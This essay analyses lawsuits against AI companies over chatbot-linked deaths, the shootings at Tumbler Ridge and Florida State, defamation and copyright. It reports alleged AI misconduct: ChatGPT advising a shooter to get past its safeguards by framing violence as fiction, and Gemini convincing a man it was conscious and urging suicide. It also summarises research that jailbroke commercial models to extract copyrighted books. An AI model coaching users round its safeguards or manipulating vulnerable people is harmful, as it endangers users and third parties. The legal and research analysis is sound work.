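In an August 2025 post on users in crisis, OpenAI said that trained reviewers examined conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company might refer the case to the police. OpenAI said it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of concern for users' privacy.

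That post appeared two months after the ban, so it would be unfair to call the June decision a breach of it. But it was public for more than five months before the shooting, while the killer was using her second account. OpenAI promised little in the post, saying only that it "may" refer a case if the threat was imminent. A user who describes violence for months without naming a time or a target might never meet that standard.

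After the shooting, Altman wrote in a letter to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" about the banned account. OpenAI's policy had left referrals to the company's judgement, but Altman's apology implied that the company should have made this one.

### Moving the cases to Canada

Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in California in April 2026, and thirty more suits followed on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the new suits were OpenAI's fault for walking away from mediation, and called its withdrawal "inexcusable" (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

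OpenAI responded with dozens of motions arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia. Its lawyers wrote that the province's interest in the tragedy "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating companies based there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). They also noted that the witnesses and records were in Canada.

Days later, British Columbia itself sued in California. Its attorney general explained that the decision not to report the shooter had been made in the United States (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). This was the 38th Tumbler Ridge suit in that court, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026).

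The province's choice weakens OpenAI's argument, because the government whose interests OpenAI invoked would rather have an American court hear the case. It does not defeat the argument, since a judge must also consider where the witnesses are and whose law applies. The forum motion does not conflict with any safety commitment, because where a company prefers to defend a suit is almost no evidence of how it treats its users.

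OpenAI responded to the province's suit by saying it "remains committed to working collaboratively with government and law enforcement officials". The attorney general had just announced that OpenAI had refused to give her government the shooter's chats. The refusal is consistent with that commitment, since OpenAI can cooperate with a police investigation while resisting an opponent's demands in a lawsuit, but the statement did not mention the refusal.

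### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

On 7 December 2026, after the plaintiffs had filed their briefs against the forum motions, OpenAI asked for dismissal on a different ground. Its lawyers argued that the company does not have the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

The comparison comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case that British Columbia relies on. A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else, but the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with their patients. The court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps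 to protect the intended victim.

Sharma notes that no court has applied that duty to an AI company. OpenAI has a reasonable case against extending it. The company doesn't diagnose its users or agree to treat them, and none of the reports describes the shooter naming a particular victim to ChatGPT. Scale is another difficulty, since OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the duty led it to report one user in a million each week, police forces would receive about 900 reports a week. Many would concern people with no plan for violence, such as novelists and angry teenagers.

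The plaintiffs reply that the company's systems had already flagged this user's conversations, its staff had read them, and someone had judged them serious enough for a ban. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," British Columbia wrote in its complaint, referring to Canada's national police. A duty limited to accounts that staff had reviewed and banned for violence would produce far fewer reports than a duty to monitor every user.

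Another suit against OpenAI may be closer to *Tarasoff*. A woman alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her, and that OpenAI had earlier deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that the company failed to warn the people named in his chats. Those people, unlike the students at Tumbler Ridge, would have been identifiable in advance. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI also denies a duty to warn in a case over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known of the gunman's plans.

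British Columbia also alleges a negligent undertaking, a claim that depends directly on OpenAI's public statements. The province says OpenAI publicly took on the task of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. OpenAI can't answer this claim by denying that it resembles a therapist, but the province would usually have to show that someone relied on OpenAI's help or that OpenAI's carelessness made the danger worse. Reliance will be hard to prove, because OpenAI promised only that it "may" refer cases, and it's unlikely that any police force relaxed its own efforts as a result.

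The no-duty argument is compatible with the August 2025 policy, which described a practice and left the company free to decide each case. The argument differs in emphasis from Altman's apology, but he can sincerely regret that the company did not report the account while his lawyers argue that the law did not require it to. They would contradict him if they also argued that reporting the account would have been wrong.

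### What 1,800 refusals can prove

In the December motion, OpenAI's lawyers also defended ChatGPT's conduct and accused the plaintiffs of quoting the shooter's conversations selectively. According to Bot Mutiny, the lawyers counted over 1,800 refusals by the chatbot and over 500 suggestions that she seek professional help.

OpenAI did not need these totals to argue that it had no duty to warn, but they support its public claim that ChatGPT has working safeguards. How strongly they support it depends on how many dangerous prompts the shooter sent, which the reported passages don't include. With 1,800 refusals, ChatGPT would have answered 200 dangerous prompts if she sent 2,000, and 18,200 if she sent 20,000.

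The totals also help the plaintiffs. Each refusal means the software had classed a prompt as unacceptable, so 1,800 refusals suggest that OpenAI had many chances to notice her again after the ban. The 100 referrals in the Raine case are likewise evidence both that a safeguard was working and that the user was in obvious trouble.

CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes reporting by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to blame her alone for evading them. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the cases, has not ruled on these questions, but in a December order on public access to the chats she called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems "a central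 issue".

OpenAI's lawyers also cited logs showing that, after updates in autumn 2025, the shooter complained about ChatGPT's replies and wrote that she would switch to another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This is decent evidence against the plaintiffs' claim that the updates made violent content easier to get. It also suggests that she had found the earlier versions more accommodating, and it does not show that she became less dangerous.

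### Whether later safeguards count as evidence

Those updates were part of a longer series of changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* had announced them, along with a plan to send sensitive conversations to OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. In February 2026 the company promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to notify if the user might need support. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described safeguards for risks that emerge gradually, a problem close to the weakness the company had admitted the previous August.

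In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly prevents a plaintiff from telling a jury that OpenAI could have done all this sooner. If a company takes a precaution after an injury, the plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The plaintiff can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the precaution was feasible if the company denies it. The rule exists so that companies do not delay repairs for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

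California's rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, is narrower. It bars evidence of later precautions when offered to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the California Supreme Court held that it does not apply to strict product liability, where the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. The manufacturer in that case had switched from an aluminium gearbox to an iron one after an accident. The court doubted that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a dangerous product unimproved just to keep evidence of the improvement out of court.

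The difference could matter a great deal to the Raines, who are suing in state court and have pleaded product liability. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, an issue also disputed in other cases, the Raines can offer the later safeguards as evidence that the earlier design was defective, which they generally cannot do if their case proceeds on negligence alone.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are in federal court, where Rule 407 applies, but the rule covers only precautions taken after the injury. OpenAI introduced the parental controls and autumn updates months before the shooting, so both sides can use them as evidence. OpenAI has already done so by citing the drop in the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

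The reasoning in *Ault* seems right for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Further deaths and lawsuits from a known weakness left in place would harm the company far more than one awkward exhibit. Consistent with this, OpenAI kept adding safeguards while the California cases were pending, though it is less clear whether the lawsuits prompted them. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the work had "already been underway", and it had announced its break reminders before the Raines sued, but after their son's death.

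The law gives companies more reason to be careful about what they publish. OpenAI reported in autumn 2025 that a new version of its GPT-5 model handled 91% of test conversations about suicide acceptably, up from 77%, and that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, the older model at issue in the California cases. Outsiders can use such figures to judge whether a safeguard works. Plaintiffs can also use them to compare the model they blame with a safer one, and courts often admit tests made after an accident even when they exclude evidence of the repairs that followed. A company worried about its next trial could make the same improvement without publishing the figures.

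## Whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech

The Raines can use OpenAI's later safeguards to prove a defect only if the court treats ChatGPT as a product. OpenAI denies that it is one, and its filings in the coordinated California cases call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review. Character.AI and Google have made similar arguments about their chatbots, and all three companies have invoked the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

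### What each label means for a lawsuit

Someone injured by a defective product can sue under strict liability without proving carelessness, as in *Ault*. The defect can lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) adds that product cases have led to punitive damages where the maker knew of a danger and gave no warning, or failed to do adequate safety studies.

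Someone injured by a service usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that the provider owed them a duty of care, acted unreasonably and so caused the injury. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI denies that it owed such a duty.

If constitutionally protected speech caused the injury, a court may have to dismiss both product liability and negligence claims. Only narrow categories of speech are unprotected, such as incitement, which is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawbreaking.

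How a court classifies a chatbot can affect whether its developer is liable for harm. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to end their life, the family might win under product law by showing that the design was unsafe, even if the developer had tested the chatbot as carefully as anyone in the industry. In a negligence case, that testing could defeat the family's claim. If the encouragement was protected speech, the court might never consider the design or the testing.

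### Character.AI and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*.

Character.AI moved to dismiss on 24 January 2025. It argued that the First Amendment bars liability for harmful speech, "including speech allegedly resulting in suicide", and compared the case to failed suits over music, films and video games. It argued in the alternative that product liability law does not cover services or intangible content. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a related argument that the chatbot is software, not a tangible good.

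Many precedents supported the speech argument. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the Washington think tank AEI, refers to "a mountain of case-law precedent". In 1988, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a young man who had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. Unlike Osbourne's songs, which were the same for every listener, the chatbot's messages were replies to what Setzer had written.

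Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead on 21 May 2025. According to the Free Speech Center, she found that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia complained of defects in the app, such as its alleged failure to check users' ages, but not where she complained of ideas or expressions within it. In an earlier case, a mother claimed that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its ideas. Another court had held that Lyft's app was a product where the claim arose from a defect in the app.

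This line is easy to apply to age checks but much harder to apply to the language model itself. Training a model not to encourage suicide is a design change whose whole purpose is to change what the model writes.

Outside groups supported both sides. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had told Conway that a model's output lacks the human intent that makes something speech, and that copyright law similarly doesn't protect material no human created. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. FIRE backed Character.AI's request for an immediate appeal, but Conway refused it in July 2025. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

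Character.AI's defence did not contradict its public statements that it cares about users' safety and wants to offer an "engaging and safe" space. A company can sincerely want that and still believe that courts may not punish it for speech. The motion may have hurt its reputation, though. Few people read most legal filings, but Garcia (2025) attached this one to her testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

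### Google and the death of Jonathan Gavalas

Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that Google denied having any role in Setzer's death in *Garcia*. But Conway allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the chatbot's underlying technology and helped integrate it into the chatbot. Treating a chatbot as a product can therefore extend liability to a company whose name isn't on the app.

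In early 2026 Google faced a suit over its own chatbot, Gemini. According to the complaint, as summarised in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, Gemini convinced Jonathan Gavalas that it was conscious, that they were in love and that he had to free it. It allegedly urged him to take his life after a "mission" at an airport failed. He died on 2 October 2025, and his father is suing for faulty design, negligence and wrongful death.

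Google moved to dismiss on 15 May 2026. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports Google's argument that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product liability. The argument has some merit, because Gemini's replies depend on what the user types and the same prompt can produce different answers, which makes them harder for a court to examine than a faulty ladder.

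Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside court in April 2025 that nobody can explain precisely why a generative model picks some words over others. National Law Review infers that such systems may not fit the usual test for a design defect, in which a plaintiff points to a safer alternative. Plaintiffs could also use Amodei's admission to argue that selling a companion chatbot whose replies nobody can predict is itself a design choice.

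Google went further in its July reply brief. According to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), the company argued that nobody can sue over a "hazard" found in words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model, or in "editorial judgments" about when Gemini should refuse to respond. It added that the First Amendment protects more than speakers and prevents forced censorship of expressive tools.

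### OpenAI and the Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued OpenAI in federal court on 10 May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman's delusions and helped him plan the attack, including choosing weapons and a time when the campus would be busy. She also alleges that ChatGPT had no proper way to pass dangerous conversations to a human reviewer.

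OpenAI has denied that it could have known of the shooter's plans. In a motion against three suits over the shooting, it also argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The company has evidently raised free speech too, since Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's response that it cannot hide behind the First Amendment.

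The argument about facts matches what OpenAI told the press. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) quotes a spokesman saying that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The magazine agrees with the company and points out that someone afraid of school shootings might also ask what would happen after one.

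OpenAI has a good precedent. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had fallen gravely ill after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms, and held that the ideas in a book are not a product. A publisher that escapes liability for wrong information would seem to have an even better defence for accurate information. But the court said aeronautical charts were different, comparing them to a compass, and other judges had already treated them as products. Joshi can argue that ChatGPT worked more like an adviser than an encyclopaedia. OpenAI's defence is strong if the chats show that ChatGPT only answered questions of fact, but it covers only part of her case if they show encouragement.

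### The word "product" in court and elsewhere

Joshi also argues that OpenAI itself describes ChatGPT as a product. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Sam Altman compared GPT-4 with "previous OpenAI products". But he also wrote that OpenAI deploys its most powerful models "as services", partly to protect its intellectual property, so the company was already using that term more than two years before the Raines sued.

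The companies' best reply is that "product" has a specific legal meaning. Banks, for example, call mortgages products, but customers don't bring product liability claims over them. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American product law, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It excludes services but includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way to tangible property. Calling a chatbot a product in marketing does not settle whether it meets that test.

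This reply mostly succeeds against the charge of hypocrisy but is less effective as a prediction of how courts will rule. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service. In suits against social media companies, however, they have split. A California state judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta in 2023 because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product". That year, a federal judge in California declined to classify whole platforms and instead considered whether each disputed feature was a product. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) wrote in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* that courts were only beginning to issue decisions about AI.

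| Company | Argument in court | Statement elsewhere | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | The chatbot is a service, and users have a right to receive its output | Its goal is a space that is "engaging and safe" | Compatible |
| Google | Decisions about when Gemini refuses are editorial judgments | Gemini is designed not to encourage self-harm but is not perfect | Different emphasis |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT is a service, not a product | Altman used both words in 2023 | Compatible |
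| OpenAI | Nobody is liable for the criminal use of facts | ChatGPT gave factual answers and encouraged no crime | Compatible |

Congress could settle by statute whether a chatbot is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, begins with a finding that AI systems "are products". That label would not necessarily expose developers to strict liability for everything, because a plaintiff complaining of a bad design under the bill would generally have to prove that the developer failed to use reasonable care, a standard close to negligence. The bill adds a separate claim for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to users.

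### Whether output can be protected speech that nobody wrote

A company seems inconsistent if it claims a chatbot's output as protected expression and then denies having written or controlled it. Character.AI avoided this problem by relying on its users' rights. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes the company's argument that listeners may receive speech "regardless of its source". In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that restricted the delivery of communist propaganda from abroad, based on the rights of its American recipients, not those of the foreign senders. On this theory, it doesn't matter whether anyone at Character.AI wrote, approved or even foresaw a reply.

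Google has made a similar argument, but its appeal to "editorial judgments" is harder to reconcile with its public statements. After the Gavalas suit, the company said its chatbots are designed not to encourage self-harm and "generally perform well", but that "AI models are not perfect", as quoted in Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*. Google also said Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline several times.

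Suppose Gemini did encourage him to die. If Google had meant it to refuse, the reply was a malfunction and expressed no one's editorial judgment. If Google had decided to allow such replies, its public statement was misleading. Google could argue that its judgment lies in the general rule for refusals and that any rule will produce some errors, just as a newspaper makes editorial judgments and still prints corrections. That would make the two statements consistent, but it would also make the error rate part of what Google chose.

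Altman's 2023 testimony shows how much control a developer has. He called language models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and wrote that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse or failure. He also wrote that OpenAI shaped GPT-4's behaviour mainly through human feedback on its responses, and that the model refused more than 99% of requests for content the company disallowed. At exactly 99%, a million such requests would produce 10,000 failures. OpenAI would have chosen to release a model with about that failure rate without choosing any of the individual replies.

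A developer can therefore truthfully deny writing a particular sentence, but it still trained the chatbot, set its refusal rules and decided to release it. Most of the design claims concern those actions.

None of this is strong evidence of insincerity. Software companies routinely argue that their software is not a product, and the speech defence is becoming standard for chatbot developers, so a company with excellent safeguards would probably raise both. The arguments are more troubling together than separately. If courts accepted that ChatGPT is not a product, that OpenAI owed no duty of care and that the output is protected speech, an injured person would have almost no claim in tort, however badly OpenAI had designed ChatGPT.

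### Section 230

The companies may also have a defense under Section 230, which since 1996 has protected online services from liability for content provided by others. A court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Protection is clear for a search engine that links to a defamatory page, but not for a chatbot that composes a new paragraph, because the developer's own system produced the words.

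Altman seemed to accept this at the 2023 hearing, where he told senators that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework and that AI needed a new approach. But in November 2025, OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences in the Raine case.

The two positions are not quite contradictory. Altman was giving his view of what the law should be, and a taxpayer who thinks a deduction is bad policy may still claim it. OpenAI might also have lost the defence if it had left it out of its answer. But Altman was speaking to legislators who were deciding whether to act. A month later, two senators at the hearing, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill to deny the immunity to generative AI. If OpenAI won a case on Section 230, it would benefit from a law that its chief executive had described to Congress as unsuitable.

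OpenAI does not appear to have made Section 230 a central defence since then. Joshi's lawyers tried to rebut it in advance, arguing in their complaint that OpenAI creates ChatGPT's answers rather than passively storing other people's information. The main arguments Law360 reports from the company's Florida motions concern foreseeability, the duty to warn, whether ChatGPT is a product, and the criminal use of facts. OpenAI could still raise Section 230 further down in a brief or later in the case.

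A Section 230 defense would also fit badly with an argument about editorial judgment. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. Other courts have ruled more favorably for platforms, but a chatbot developer that claimed its system's replies as its own speech would risk the same ruling. *Bouck*, a case about unlawful content on a social media platform, suggests another risk. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) reports that the judge let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of such content. That ruling came on a motion to dismiss and doesn't bind other courts.

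### Accuracy warnings and *Walters v. OpenAI*

OpenAI has had more success relying on its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia and lost on 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence.

Adams (2026) explains the result in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a later Delaware ruling. The Georgia court asked whether a reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and whether the journalist had believed it. The evidence showed that ChatGPT had shown him disclaimers and that he had soon worked out that the story was false. Walters also argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it invented things. The court rejected this as proof of "actual malice", which means publishing something while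 knowing it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

OpenAI's warnings are compatible with its promotion of ChatGPT's accuracy, at least in Altman's testimony. He wrote that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content, and on the same page that its answers might be wrong. If a model was right 50% of the time, a 40% improvement would make it right 70% of the time, and it would still need a warning. This reasoning would not apply to an advertisement that mentioned the improvement without the warning.

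Google relied on *Walters* in defending a suit by Robby Starbuck, an activist who alleges that its AI tools falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any disclaimers, and the judge could not determine at that stage their wording or who had seen them. Starbuck also alleges that he notified Google's legal department before its tools produced the 22 outputs he is suing over, whereas Walters had no comparable evidence that OpenAI knew of a problem.

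One of Google's arguments in that case shows how far a developer may go to disown its chatbot's words. Starbuck relied on a statement by Google's own AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that the statement was unreliable because Starbuck's own position was that the AI routinely made things up about him. Google is probably right that the statement was unreliable, since chatbots often invent facts about their own operation. But Adams would not assume, before seeing any evidence, that all of the AI's output was false.

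Disclaimers of this kind will help the companies less in the cases about deaths. A notice that a chatbot can be inaccurate doesn't warn parents that their child may fall in love with the chatbot. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, and Conway found that allegation sufficient for a failure-to-warn claim.

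## Copyright briefs and tests of what models memorise

In copyright cases, AI companies make factual claims about what their models contain, and researchers have tested several of these claims. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits, most of which challenge the use of copyrighted works for training. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented Anthropic, Meta and Stability AI in some of these lawsuits.

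The companies' main defence is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market. A company has good arguments about purpose and market effect if its model only learned about language from a novel, but weaker ones if the model can recite the novel.

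### What the companies told the courts

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s Motion To Dismiss Highlights Just How Weak NYT’s Copyright Case* (2024) quotes OpenAI's reply that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to OpenAI, this person needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a "bug" that the company had promised to fix, and used deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The prompts also included parts of the articles.

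OpenAI didn't need the hacking allegation to win its motion to dismiss, so the passage reveals more than a standard defence would about how the company wanted people to see the case.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, Anthropic's lawyers wrote that its models learn "statistical correlations" from their training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, the company relied on its filters. Judge William Alsup recorded in June 2025 that Anthropic had put software between its users and its model so that no infringing text would reach users.

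Meta told the court in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case brought by authors, that it had trained Llama to model language statistically and produce original text. In London, Stability AI denied that its image generator, Stable Diffusion, stored the photographs that Getty Images accused it of copying.

OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google told the office that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model itself. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) quotes both statements. Both companies commented voluntarily, so their statements deserve more weight than claims in a pleading.

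### How researchers measure memorisation

A model memorises a piece of its training text when it stores that text in its weights. Nobody can find the text by inspecting the weights, so researchers look for it in the model's output. If the model reproduces a long enough passage, they have extracted it, and the model must have memorised it.

In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 words. Shorter matches are unreliable evidence of memorisation, because a capable writer of English will sometimes write the same phrase by chance.

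A model usually picks each token at random from a set of weighted options, so researchers can also multiply the probabilities of the 50 tokens to get the chance that the model produces the passage. If the model gave each correct token a 90% chance, the chance of the whole passage would be 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%, roughly once in 200 tries. For text that the model has not memorised, the chance is normally far smaller.

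OpenAI complained that the *Times* had prompted ChatGPT with parts of the newspaper's own articles. Scientists use the same method to test for memorisation. It is a fair way to find out what a model has stored, but it is little guide to what ordinary users see.

### Books inside open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the test to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested a passage starting every ten characters in each book and counted it as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of completing it exactly.

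Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On this measure, the passages it could complete covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and those it had at least a 50% chance of completing covered 43%. When prompted with the book's first few words, the model wrote out a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. It had also memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

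To check for false positives, the researchers tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. In these checks, they extracted only copyright notices and widely repeated quotations.

Both sides can cite real evidence from these results. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. A company can cite that average to support its claim that memorisation is rare, but some books are exceptions, and their authors can cite the memorised text.

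The results for the authors suing Meta were mixed too. The model could complete less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, after whom the case is named. But when the researchers supplied longer stretches of the original, it could complete most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by his fellow plaintiff Ta-Nehisi Coates. This variation helps Meta in one respect. Cooper and colleagues argue that it makes class actions a poor fit for memorisation claims, because a court would have to examine each book separately.

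### Books inside commercial chatbots

Companies that run their own chatbots can filter what people do with them, which Meta cannot do once people have downloaded its weights. A fair test of those companies' claims therefore has to include their safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of four commercial models, run in August and September 2025. It counts only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book. The table shows the results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

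| Model | Share of book extracted | Longest passage | Jailbreak needed | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards. Jailbreaking took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against treating the figures as a ranking. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Most of their other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, though they also extracted nearly all of *1984* from Claude. None of the models could continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended.

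The results of this test are fairly favourable to OpenAI. Its complaint about thousands of manipulative attempts reasonably describes what it took to extract text from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. This difficulty is consistent with OpenAI having worked on the "bug" it promised to fix, although the *Times* had tested earlier models. But the test still extracted about 3,200 words of the novel, and further runs that started afresh at each chapter extracted more. OpenAI's statement that its models do not store copies was therefore too broad, at least in the technical sense of "copy".

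The test is stronger evidence against Anthropic's claim about filters. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not alleged that any infringing text reached users, so Alsup had no reason to test the software. Within three months of his ruling, outsiders had extracted nearly all of two copyrighted novels from Anthropic's model. They first had to bypass the safeguards and pay about $120 for a book, far more than it costs in a shop, so few readers would bother. The filters probably protect authors in ordinary use, but they don't make copying impossible.

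Google and xAI have less of an excuse, because their models began reproducing the book when asked. Google's filter interrupted some runs, but the researchers found ways to continue. They reported their results to all four companies in September 2025 and found three months later that the method still worked on some systems.

### A disputed study of fine-tuning

Companies also sell fine-tuning, in which customers train a finished model further on their own examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including one unbroken passage of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row.

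Cooper, who took part in both of the earlier extraction studies, rejects the headline figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). Cooper points out that the percentage counts any match of five words or more, such as "two cups on the table", pooled from 100 attempts at every passage. The plot summaries also gave the models names, events and distinctive words from the original, so a model could match some phrases by rearranging its prompt. Liu and colleagues removed phrases of five or more words that also appeared in the summary, but not phrases the model had assembled from different parts of it.

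Cooper explains that people involved in current or possible lawsuits had asked about citing the paper. Until December 2025, Cooper worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant in the *Times* case. But Cooper's studies contain some of the best evidence against the companies.

Cooper also objected that the paper did not show how long the matches were. A version of the paper does give their lengths, which support much of the criticism. In the larger set of tests, where the models had trained on a different author's work, matches covered an average of 49% of each book, but 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of the matched words, which is less than 3% of a typical book. The paper includes controls for chance overlap with unrelated books, but these don't rule out that the summaries may have helped the models produce matching text. A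 better check would have been to run the whole experiment on books published after the models' training.

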